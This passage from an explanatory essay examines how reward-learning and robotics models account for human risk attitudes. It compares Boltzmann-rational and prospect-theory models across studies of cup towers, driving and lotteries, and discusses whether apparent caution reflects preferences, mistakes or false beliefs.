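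This is fairly favorable to the random-error model. Nine choices in ten are correct, and the wrong ones tend to be between options of similar value. At 80%, the average loss over all choices is less than 2% of the prize. But the errors at any given probability are all in the same direction, so more data will not average them out. From choices at 80%, the learner will estimate the prize at about three-quarters of its true value, and from choices at 5%, at 2.6 times its true value. If the data mix probabilities, its estimate will depend on which lotteries the raters saw.

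## The view that risk attitudes must be modelled explicitly

Some robotics researchers want models of people to include separate terms for risk, because a mistake that does a person little harm can still matter to a robot that has to predict the person's choice. For example, a robot stacking cups beside a person has to predict which cup the person will reach for. If it predicts wrongly, the two get in each other's way, however small the difference in points between the options.

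Kwon and colleagues keep the exponential formula of the Boltzmann-rational model and replace the expected reward inside it with the option's value under CPT:

P(c) = exp(β × CPT(c)) / Σ exp(β × CPT(c′))

They put the reference point at a reward of zero. The Boltzmann-rational model is the special case in which all the CPT parameters equal 1, so the new model can fit any set of choices at least as well.

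### The yellow light

The first test was an online survey in which 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and cost a smaller fine. If they accelerated, the light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. Some questions stated this probability, others gave it as a record of earlier cars (19 red lights in 380, for example), and others left it out. Participants answered one round of questions with eight seconds per question and another with no time limit.

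Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice at 95%, where accelerating costs $475 on average, but the worse one at 5%, where accelerating costs only $25 on average, less than the fine for being late. Participants chose the better option 93% of the time when it was far better than the other, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices.

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to these choices and measured how far the predicted shares were from the actual ones, using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lower scores mean a closer match. The CPT model scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann-rational model −3.3. If the logarithm is natural, the typical divergence was about eleven times smaller under CPT. The whole advantage came from the 5% questions. At 95%, where the safe choice was also optimal, the two models did not differ significantly.

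The paper's introduction describes a driver who risks trying to get through a light before it turns red, whereas the surveyed drivers were too cautious. To test excessive risk-taking, the researchers simulated drivers who accelerate even though the light turns red 95% of the time. The CPT model again fitted better, and its lead shrank as the simulated drivers chose more sensibly. Its advantage therefore comes from being able to predict that most people will take the worse option, whether that is the risky or the cautious one.

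### The two towers

In the second task, a person and a robot arm build a tower out of cups. A stable tower always stands and earns 20 points. An unstable one takes less effort and earns 105 points, but collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. With points as reward, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the stable tower a probability of

exp(20β) / (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

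The predicted probability of building the stable tower is 50% when β is zero and falls as β rises. As with the sure $100, no β of zero or more makes the safe option the more likely choice, so if most people build the stable tower, the model's closest prediction is an even split.

Fifty people took part in an online version. They knew the points but had to judge the risk from five videos of each tower. The stable tower succeeded in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower in one. A large majority preferred the stable tower. The CPT model's log divergence was −8.7 and the Boltzmann-rational model's was −1.3, with almost no spread. With natural logarithms, −1.3 is about what an even split would score if 85% of people chose the stable tower, so the Boltzmann-rational model evidently could get no closer to people's choices than an even split.

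Ten people from Stanford University then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice trials, each built one tower with a robot that used the CPT model and one with a robot that used the Boltzmann-rational model. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann-rational robot predicted they would build the other tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the CPT robot, people finished sooner and rated the work as more efficient. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers treat as a sign of safety because interference forced the arm to take longer paths. The distance result is borderline, since the reported t statistic is 2.24 and a two-sided test at the 5% level with ten people requires 2.26. Participants also tended to prefer the CPT robot, but not significantly.

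Kwon and colleagues stress that the CPT robot only anticipated people's caution and planned around it. The robot did not avoid risk itself, so the study gives no reason for a robot to copy that caution.

The significance tests for the model fits deserve less weight than the choices themselves. The researchers drew 30 plausible sets of parameters for each model, and their test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, so it seems to compare the 30 sampled fits rather than the 50 people. Such a test can show that one model fits the pooled choices better, but not that it would predict new people's choices better.

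The comparison also gives CPT an advantage, because the rival model has to treat points as reward. With a slightly concave reward, such as points raised to the power 0.96, the rival model would also predict that people choose the stable tower, since the two towers differ by only one point on average. The cup studies are therefore evidence against risk neutrality in points, but not against expected utility.

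### Where the reference point sits

The towers are in fact an awkward example for CPT. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and zero as the reference point, the stable tower is worth

20^0.88 ≈ 14.0

and the unstable tower is worth

w⁺(0.2) × 105^0.88 ≈ 0.261 × 60.1 ≈ 15.7

The model predicts that the median person would build the unstable tower, but most people built the stable one. Probability weighting makes a 20% chance more attractive, so something else must explain why most people avoided the risky tower. With γ left at 0.61 and zero as the reference point, a fitted model predicts the stable tower only if α is below about 0.81.

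Loss aversion is another possibility. Suppose people think of the 20 points as already theirs and measure everything from there. The stable tower is then worth 0. The unstable tower is a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 20:

0.261 × 85^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.669 × 20^0.88 ≈ 13.0 − 21.0 = −8.0

The stable tower now wins easily, with the same points, probabilities and parameters. Moving the reference point to 2 points instead of 20 is enough to put it slightly ahead, at 12.7 against 12.6.

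So CPT's predictions depend on the reference point. A modeller who fixes it at zero can still match the data by bending the value curve, but the two explanations predict different behaviour on new tasks. If you take the stable tower away, someone who was afraid of losing a sure 20 points no longer has that reason to avoid the unstable one, but someone whose value curve is strongly bent still discounts the 105 points as much as before.

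### A test on new choices

A smaller study in the appendix of the same paper is in some ways better evidence. Seventeen people played two maze games. In each game they saw two versions of a maze, with the same walls but different rewards, and knew there was a 95% chance that they were in the first version and a 5% chance that they were in the second. They had two minutes to find a route. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to a person's moves in one game and tested it on the same person's moves in the other. The CPT model predicted the new moves significantly better.

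The choices resemble the fourfold pattern. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a sure 2, although the gamble is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a route worth about 0.9 over one that paid 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 10, although the second was worth slightly more on average. With zero as the reference point, the 1992 median parameters predict both majority choices without any fitting. No reward that is concave in points can explain the first choice, but a reward with a less usual shape could, so the maze choices don't refute expected utility as the Allais choices do. They are still harder to explain away than the tower choices.

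### Coherent risk measures

Robotics researchers had already modelled caution in another way. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) describe a person by a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and a risk measure, which is a rule for turning an uncertain cost into a single number. The simplest such rule is to take the average, which treats the person as risk-neutral in cost.

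One reason not to put all the caution into the cost function is a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone follows expected utility theory and, however rich they are, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin showed that this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A utility curve bent enough to explain modest caution about small stakes therefore implies absurd caution about large ones. The theorem applies to utility defined over total wealth. Defining reward over gains and losses avoids the problem, but then the learner needs a reference point to measure them from.

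Singh and colleagues restrict themselves to coherent risk measures, a family from mathematical finance that obeys four rules:

- If one option costs no more than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to an option raises its risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs taken together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

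The best-known member is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of cases. Suppose a trip costs nothing extra on 90% of days and $100 extra on the other 10%. CVaR is $100 over the worst 10% of days and $50 over the worst 20%, because half of those days have no extra cost. Over all days, it is $10, the ordinary average. Changing the fraction is therefore enough to represent attitudes from near-total pessimism to risk neutrality.

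A theorem from the same literature gives every coherent risk measure a common form. For a cost Z that takes the value Zᵢ in case i,

risk(Z) = max over p′ in S of Σ p′ᵢ × Zᵢ

Here S is a set of probability distributions, and the modelled person judges an option by its lowest expected value under any distribution in S. For CVaR over the worst 20%, S contains all distributions in which no outcome is more than five times as likely as it really is. The chance of a bad day can therefore rise from 10% to 50%, which gives the same $50. The person is risk-neutral if S contains only the true distribution, and cares only about the worst case if S contains every distribution.

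The set also allows for people who dislike not knowing the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether a red ball or a black ball pays $10. No single estimate of the second urn's contents is consistent with both preferences. But if the person's set for that urn runs from 30% to 70% red, a draw from it is worth $3 whichever colour pays, compared with $5 for a draw from the first.

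The family ranges from risk neutrality to extreme caution, so it omits the risk-seeking half of the fourfold pattern. It cannot represent a general preference for long shots, which most of the maze players showed.

### Inferring the cost and the risk measure together

When a driver's cost function is already known, Singh and colleagues can estimate S, the set of distributions the driver guards against. They start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to rule some out. If the driver could have braked slightly more or slightly less but did neither, then no small change would have helped under the distribution the driver was guarding against. This puts a ceiling on the worst-case cost the driver could have had in mind, so any distribution that gives the chosen action a higher expected cost cannot be in S. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, about 20 observed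 actions were enough to recover S closely.

When the cost is unknown too, the method treats it as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the car in front. The weights and the probabilities then appear only as products, and the algorithm solves for a table of products. Suppose the pessimistic probabilities are 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for not braking, and the cost weights are 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for speed:

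| | Distance | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Leader does not brake | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Since the probabilities sum to one and so do the weights, the row sums give back the probabilities and the column sums the weights. The algorithm does not force the table to be a product of one list of probabilities and one list of weights, however, so in general the split is only approximate. (How far choices can separate values from risk attitudes at all is a question in its own right.)

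For people who plan several moves ahead, this exact approach becomes intractable. The researchers then go back to the Boltzmann formula, with risk in place of expected cost:

P(action) is proportional to exp(−β × risk(action))

They adjust the cost weights and the boundaries of S together until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow a leading car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car would carry on, speed up or slow down, each with a probability of 30%, or change lanes, with a probability of 10%. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide data for fitting the models and another minute for testing them. The comparison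 model had the same cost features and exponential formula, but used expected costs calculated from the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model's error in predicting the distance between the cars was lower for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22% and by about 11% on average. Its error in predicting speed relative to the leader was also about 11% lower on average, though it was very slightly higher for one driver. These improvements are modest, but they were measured on driving data not used to fit the models.

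The risk-sensitive model improved predictions mainly for cautious drivers. For one driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader, the inferred set of probabilities put the leader's chance of braking between 50% and 85%, when the true figure was 30%. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted distance for this driver by 22%. At one point when the cars had drawn close together, it assigned a probability of about 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would close in further. For a driver who stayed only about three car lengths behind, the inferred set was close to the true probabilities, and the two models did about equally well.

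The researchers also argue that changing the cost weights alone could not have produced this result. For the most cautious driver, both models learned similar weights, yet one predicted much better. The weight on getting too close to the leader did differ, at 0.09 in one model and 0.05 in the other, but the risk-neutral model could have been fitted with a higher weight, and that did not improve the fit. A more serious problem is that participants had to guess the probabilities. A driver who wrongly expects the leader to brake half the time behaves just like one who knows the odds and is guarding against the worst.

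Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built a version closer to prospect theory. Their simulated agents learn by comparing what happens with what they expected, and value each surprise using a curve that can bend differently for good and bad surprises. Outcomes therefore count as gains or losses relative to the agent's own expectation, although the curve's reference point is formally zero. The algorithm takes the rewards as given and infers the shape of the curve. It reproduced the behaviour of simulated agents in a grid world and of simulated passengers deciding whether to accept a ride at the current price, with prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. Neither test involved people, so the results show that the algorithm can recover a curve of roughly the right kind, but they don't show that people have such a curve.

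### Recent studies with people

Newer work has added little direct evidence. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) let an agent infer its partner's risk attitude as the two worked together. Teamwork was better than when the agent assumed a rational partner, but the partners were simulated. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) collected choices between lotteries from 360 people in the United States, a much larger sample than in any of the robot studies, and describes their behaviour with four-parameter prospect-theory models, in which one parameter represents how decisively people choose. However, the study was designed to compare people with language models, and it treats the 360 as a single population.

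The most relevant recent experiment is a pilot by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Ten people held the handle of a robot and had half a second to reach a target 25 centimetres away. The robot either helped or pushed the handle sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, people could relax or press against a possible push in advance, which took effort. Five people nearly always pressed, while the other five pressed more often as a push became more likely.

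Lin and colleagues fitted both CPT and a plain logistic regression, an S-shaped curve with no psychological assumptions, and the two did about equally well. The CPT parameters also shifted a good deal when the researchers changed the starting values of the fit. For three of the five people who adjusted to the odds, the fit gave the usual inverted-S weighting, and for the other two it gave the opposite shape.

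These five mostly pressed on fewer than 10% of trials when the probability of a push was 10%, and more than half of them pressed on more than 90% when it was 90%. The researchers take this as a sign that people misperceive extreme probabilities. Taken at face value, this behaviour is the reverse of the 1992 pattern, but it need not involve any distortion. Suppose success has a utility of 1, and failure and the effort of pressing each have a utility of −1. Pressing is then better than relaxing by 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a push. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 would press about 2% of the time at 10% and 98% of the time at 90%.

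The five who nearly always pressed don't clearly support a risk term either. The fitted CPT model accounts for their choices with an effort cost close to zero, and one participant told the researchers that the extra effort was no concern. A Boltzmann-rational model with the same low effort cost would predict much the same choices.

People also aren't always cautious. In UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots*, participants chose a path through a crowded virtual grocery store where some of the other shoppers had COVID. They focused on the certain reward for finishing quickly and gave little thought to the risk of infection. A robot built to assume that people avoid risk would have predicted their choices badly.

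### The price of the extra terms

All these models risk overfitting. Kwon and colleagues add five parameters to β, including separate exponents for gains and losses, while each two-option question yields only one number, the share of people who chose each option. Any model that can assign the worse option a probability above 50% will fit that number. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the risk when data are scarce, and point out that both models learned from the same amount of data. Overfitting is still a problem if the models are tested on the same choices they learned from. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that, in simulation, the extra parameters made learning less efficient when the person really followed expected utility theory.

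The tests with the 17 maze players and the ten drivers answer the worry better, because the models had to predict new behaviour. Even the driving model showed some overfitting. In the cautious driver's test run, it predicted too much braking and too little acceleration at a few moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely. Singh and colleagues think more than a minute of training data would help. Using published parameters instead of fitting them also saves data, but the tower example shows that these parameters can shift predictions in the wrong direction when the reference point is wrong.

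CPT is also hard to extend from a single decision to a sequence. Suppose a prize depends on winning two coin flips in a row. If the person treats this as a single 25% chance, the median parameters give it a weight of 0.29, which is too high. If the person evaluates one flip at a time, the weight is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18, which is too low. The modeller therefore has to guess how the person breaks up the prospect. In the maze study, Kwon and colleagues computed the values of later positions by ordinary planning and then applied CPT to those values. Singh and colleagues nest one risk assessment inside another, which keeps the modelled person's judgments consistent over time. But this assumes orderly planning that real drivers may not do, and their driving model looks only two manoeuvres ahead.

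Finally, a robot that uses CPT needs the rewards and probabilities the person is facing. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it can often learn them from experience, for instance by counting how many unstable towers fall. This is reasonable for stacking cups, where the same situation recurs. It is much less reasonable for a rater comparing two pieces of advice, since there may be no record of what could go wrong or how likely it is. The set of distributions in the driving study partly avoids this problem, because the learner estimates the set from behaviour and doesn't need the true probabilities. But the set then mixes the driver's beliefs about the road with their willingness to take risks.

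## The view that apparent risk attitudes are errors or mistaken beliefs

Some economists and roboticists think that much of what looks like a risk attitude is either a mistake in working out what an option is worth or a false belief about what will happen. The risk term in the driving model doesn't distinguish a driver who dislikes risk from one who has misjudged how often the leading car brakes, or from one who knows the odds but uses them badly. If these researchers are right, adding a risk term to the model replaces one wrong interpretation of the driver's behavior with another.

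### How well the patterns hold up

There is little doubt that people behave this way. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. Sixteen of the questions had produced a clear majority in 1979, and 15 of those produced a majority on the same side when all countries were pooled. Country by country, 81% of the effects were significant and in the original direction, though 77% were smaller than in 1979. The least reliable question replicated in only 15% of countries and the most reliable in all of them.

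The study used the original questions, so it can't show how people would answer different ones. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the Allais pattern to be fragile when the questions change.

Loss aversion also holds up, though at a somewhat lower level than the well-known estimate of 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists lower estimates from earlier meta-analyses. One from 2014, on consumers' choices between brands, gave estimates of 1.49 and 1.73, and one from 2018, on 17 studies of lotteries that mix gains and losses, gave an estimate of 1.31. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, a person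 with a λ of 1.31 accepts an even chance of losing $100 once the possible gain reaches $131, while a person with a λ of 1.955 requires a possible gain of about $196.

None of this explains why people choose as they do, a complaint Nilsson and Juslin make about the 19-country study in *Replications will not help*. They argue that lottery questions largely measure how well people handle numbers and abstractions such as "probability", and that lotteries have done badly at identifying stable differences in people's willingness to take risks. They add that a typical person shows not much more than half of the expected paradoxes, so the pooled pattern may describe few individuals. Their supporting claim that the patterns replicate best in the most educated countries is harder to assess. Ruggeri and colleagues found no demographic variable that consistently predicted choices, but their finding concerns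 differences between individuals rather than countries.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

If people's odd valuations of lotteries are reactions to risk itself, they should disappear when the risk is removed. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, giving a 90% chance of $25. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter pays the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain.

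People valued each set of boxes by going through a list of sure sums that rose in one-dollar steps and marking where they began to prefer the sum to the boxes. This gives the certainty equivalent of a lottery, but a mirror has a correct value, and anyone who marks a different sum risks getting less money than they could have.

The 184 people in the main experiment priced the mirrors much as they priced the lotteries. They overvalued a mirror with $25 in 10 of its boxes and undervalued one with $25 in 90, and both errors reversed when the boxes held losses. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

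Something like loss aversion also appeared. Suppose half the boxes hold $14 and half hold a $10 loss. As a mirror, this set pays exactly $2, with no possibility of losing. People still tended to demand much larger gains before they would choose such a set over nothing, and the effect was about 80% as strong as in lotteries.

The same people tended to make errors in both tasks. Their average errors in mirrors and in lotteries, measured in the direction prospect theory predicts, had a correlation of 0.62. A pure risk attitude would produce the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of people showed that combination. Carrying answers over from one task to the other can't explain this, because the results barely changed when Oprea compared only the task each person did first.

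Oprea concludes that lotteries are complex, in that combining their parts into a single value takes effort, and that people use shortcuts to avoid that effort. On this account, most of the classic pattern consists of mistakes and is weak evidence of anyone's taste for risk. The arithmetic alone does not seem to be the obstacle, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. But asking people to state a price directly, instead of going down a list, changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

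A crude shortcut could look like a risk attitude. Suppose someone works out a gamble's expected value, doesn't quite trust it, and settles halfway between it and the middle of a list that runs from $0 to $25. They will price a 10% chance of winning $25 at $7.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $17.50 instead of $22.50. For losses, they will treat a 10% chance of losing $25 as a loss of $7.50, and a 90% chance as a loss of $17.50. These valuations show the whole fourfold pattern, even though the person has no feelings about risk.

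A learner that assumes errors are random does no better with a person whose apparent risk attitude is a mistake than with one whose risk attitude is real. The problem would also extend beyond lotteries. A rater scoring a long answer with nine sound paragraphs and one bad one also has to combine many parts into a single value, so they could show apparent probability weighting even when nothing is uncertain.

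### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused people, as Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays. Three-quarters got at least one wrong. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median person priced mirrors at exactly their value and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

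About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with usually about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4%, higher than in the full sample of any of the earlier studies.

Simonsohn argues that such confusion automatically produces the pattern that prospect theory describes. A person who marks the list at random will usually overprice a 10% chance of $25, because most of the list lies above $2.50, and underprice a 90% chance, because most of the list lies below $22.50. Confused people would do this with both lotteries and mirrors, which could also produce Oprea's correlation. When people choose between two options, random answers instead pull the result towards fifty-fifty, which tends to hide the pattern. The same distinction applies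 to reward learning. Careless scores on a scale make good answers look worse and bad answers look better, whereas a low β was designed to represent careless comparisons.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replies that the reversal depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the mean valuations of mirrors still depart from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to train people, with feedback after each mistake, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them, so one early mistake is poor evidence that someone was still confused later. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, then defends using the median.

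The two summaries are compatible. Most participants who answered every question correctly also priced the mirrors correctly, and a minority mispriced them, usually in the predicted direction. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of all deviations went that way. But on a list that runs evenly from $0 to $25, random marks would land on the predicted side 90% of the time for the 10% and 90% sets, and 75% of the time for the 25% and 75% sets. So the direction of the errors doesn't show whether they came from a shared shortcut or from carelessness. The correlation among participants who answered every question correctly is better evidence for Oprea's interpretation, although some of them were evidently careless too.

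Simple choices would avoid the problem with the list, but the first two experiments to use them had conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider, in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Wu's experiment found large differences. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference when they were mirrors.

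### Whether a mistake can be a preference

Peter Wakker, who wrote a standard textbook on prospect theory, accepts that riskless options can produce these patterns but objects to what Oprea infers from this. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also didn't think the patterns were peculiar to risk. They derived the value function from general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. Wakker therefore argues that finding similar behaviour without risk supports their theory.

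Much of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Oprea reserves the word for what would actually be good for the person, and says so in a footnote. Most economists use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, wise or not. In Oprea's sense, the claim that the patterns are not true risk preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky already believed. Wakker argues that the claim is false in the usual sense, because risk preferences are still risk preferences when they share features with other preferences. Complexity may well explain probability weighting, but that wouldn't mean probability weighting doesn't exist.

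In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also rejects the stronger reading, saying that the 2024 paper does not propose to replace prospect theory with complexity. Both sides therefore accept prospect theory as a description of what people choose.

The two senses suit different purposes in reward learning. A robot that predicts which cup someone will reach for needs the preference revealed by that person's choices, mistakes included. A system meant to learn what the person values needs something closer to Oprea's sense, so it matters a good deal which choices are mistakes.

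### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked whether anyone can tell when a choice is a mistake. They call a choice improvable if an adviser who had the same information, fully understood what the person wanted and could calculate without difficulty would have chosen differently. They compared three ways of detecting such choices in several experiments, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

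In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was one dollar above the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and one dollar below it in the other half, so a person who maximised average payoff would take the sure sum half the time. People who filled in a form about each option before choosing took it 74% of the time. When the experimenters cut both options' probabilities to a fifth of their original values, the share of choices going to the safer option fell by 15 percentage points, which is the common-ratio effect again.

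One test of whether people understood the options had them fill in a form with the chance and payoff of each outcome. They got 11% of the forms wrong. People took the sure sum 67% of the time after an incorrect form and 75% of the time after a correct one. If caution came from misunderstanding, it should be more common after an incorrect form, so this test gives no reason to call caution a mistake. But the test misses many mistakes. In riskless versions of the task, where one option is simply worth more, about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct form.

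Another test is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. In a group that chose before seeing any forms, those who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the sure sum only 43% of the time, against 78% for everyone else. By this test, the risky choices are the mistakes. But a follow-up with 600 people suggests that such doubts are more often about the outcome than about the decision. When people were less than fully confident about a choice between lotteries, the top-rated reason in half the cases was that the option they had picked was risky. They gave the top rating to a reason implying that they might have chosen badly in only 22% of cases.

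The last test, Oprea's, checks whether the same pattern appears in a riskless task, where it is certainly an error. At first it seemed to, which would make caution a mistake by this test. Without any forms to fill in, people took the plainly stated sum 76% of the time against a lottery and 64% of the time against a riskless formula. When Bernheim and colleagues tried to make the absence of risk clearer, the results of the two tasks diverged. The table shows how often people took the plain sum. Correct calculation would give 50% in the riskless column.

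| Version of the experiment | Against a lottery | Against a riskless equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 64% |
| Form completed before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that the task involves no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% |

Caution about lotteries barely changes, while the apparent caution in riskless tasks shrinks and eventually disappears. The forms may explain this difference. In 12% of riskless tasks, people described a certain payment as a gamble, and in those tasks they took the plain sum 71% of the time. They were apparently applying their ordinary attitude to risk where there was no risk. This mistake about riskless tasks is not evidence that people also make a mistake about lotteries.

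The same data bear on two of Oprea's replies. One is that mistakes on the quiz merely identified inattentive people who take shortcuts everywhere. If so, people who made no mistakes should have shown less of the pattern in lotteries, but they showed slightly more. The other is that feedback cured the confusion, but early mistakes still predicted later ones.

The dispute was still open in late 2026, though the largest new body of evidence went against Oprea's reading. Bernheim and colleagues have shown that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which of a rater's lottery choices are mistakes and which are preferences. They do not claim to have shown that caution about small sums is sensible. They found some sign that people avoid options they have to calculate because they distrust their own arithmetic, and none of the three tests can rule out a mistake that does not show up on a form.

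### Slippery ground

A rater who reasons perfectly can still mislead a learner if they have the facts wrong. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested how much beliefs about the world shape feedback in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Their 211 participants, mostly students, helped plan routes for an elf crossing a grid with holes in it to fetch a cookie. The short route ran along the edges of the holes, and the long one kept clear of them.

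All participants had the same goal of getting the elf to the cookie without falling. They saw either a grassy or an icy landscape and received one of two messages at random. One message described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe. The other described the ground as extremely slippery, so that the elf might slide off. The messages did not recommend a route, to keep participants from just obeying them. Participants never saw the elf walk any of the routes, so nothing in the games could correct their beliefs.

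Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes and gave three kinds of feedback. In one game, they picked the better of two routes. In another, they dragged points on a planned route to correct it. In a third, they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced a new plan, a variant of switching off a robot. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground.

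The analysis splits the effect of the message into two paths. One runs through the participant's belief about slipping and the other does not. To get the first, multiply the message's effect on the belief by the belief's effect on the feedback. All figures are in standard deviations, and the minus signs mean that the reassuring message moved feedback away from the cautious routes:

| Landscape | Message → belief | Belief → feedback | Effect through belief (95% interval) | Remaining effect |
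|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

In total, the message shifted feedback by about one standard deviation, a large effect for a few lines of text. Changed beliefs account for a little over half of this shift on grass and about a third on ice. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably won't remove the problem.

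The remaining effect is hard to interpret. Some participants may have followed the hint in the message despite its neutral wording, or a single rating on a five-point scale may have missed part of what they believed. The evidence that beliefs changed the feedback is also weaker than the evidence that messages changed beliefs, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but could only measure the beliefs. They did not train an agent on the feedback, so the experiment shows that mistaken beliefs affect the data but not how much harm this does.

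Even so, it adds evidence from people for a concern that had been supported mostly by theory and simulation. For example, Skalse and Abate had shown that a learner with slightly wrong transition probabilities can infer a badly wrong reward. Shaheen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ze Gong and Yu Zhang showing that a learner that ignores a person's false beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

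A small example shows why the feedback alone doesn't reveal the cause. Let a fall cost 100 points and a detour cost 3, and let the true chance of falling from the edge be 1%. The edge then costs 1 point on average, so it is the better route. Here are three raters who all choose the detour:

- Ana thinks the chance of falling is 4%.
- Ben knows it is 1% but gives it a weight of about 4%, as Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters imply for losses.
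- Chloe knows it is 1% and minds a fall four times as much as the scoring suggests, as if it cost 400 points.

The standard learner can explain a consistent preference for the detour only by inferring that the penalty for a fall exceeds 300 points. That inference is correct for Chloe but not for Ana or Ben. A learner with a term for probability weighting could interpret Ben's choices correctly, but it might well attribute the same distortion to Ana, who has only been misinformed.

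### Simplify, inform or model

If caution comes from the effort of combining many parts into one value, the designer should ask easier questions. For example, the designer could ask for comparisons instead of scores, include fewer outcomes in each question, and check that raters understand what they are comparing. In the experiments with riskless tasks, a one-line reminder removed much of the false caution, which suggests that these changes are worth making. But the same care did not change caution about real lotteries, which suggests that the benefit is limited.

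A designer who showed raters only each option's average outcome would oversimplify the choice. This would spare raters the arithmetic, but the designer would be deciding in advance that only the average matters, and a rater with a considered dislike of risk would have no way to express it.

If Ana's feedback comes from a false belief about the odds, telling Ana the true odds should change it. In the elf experiment, plain text appeared to do this even when the picture suggested otherwise. If nobody knows the true odds, the designer can at least ask raters how likely they think the bad outcome is and record their answers with their choices. Letting raters watch the agent act would also help, though Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious rater may never allow the action that would prove the rater wrong. Gong and Zhang's method instead estimates the person's beliefs and rewards together,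 though how far choices alone can support such an estimate is a separate mathematical question.

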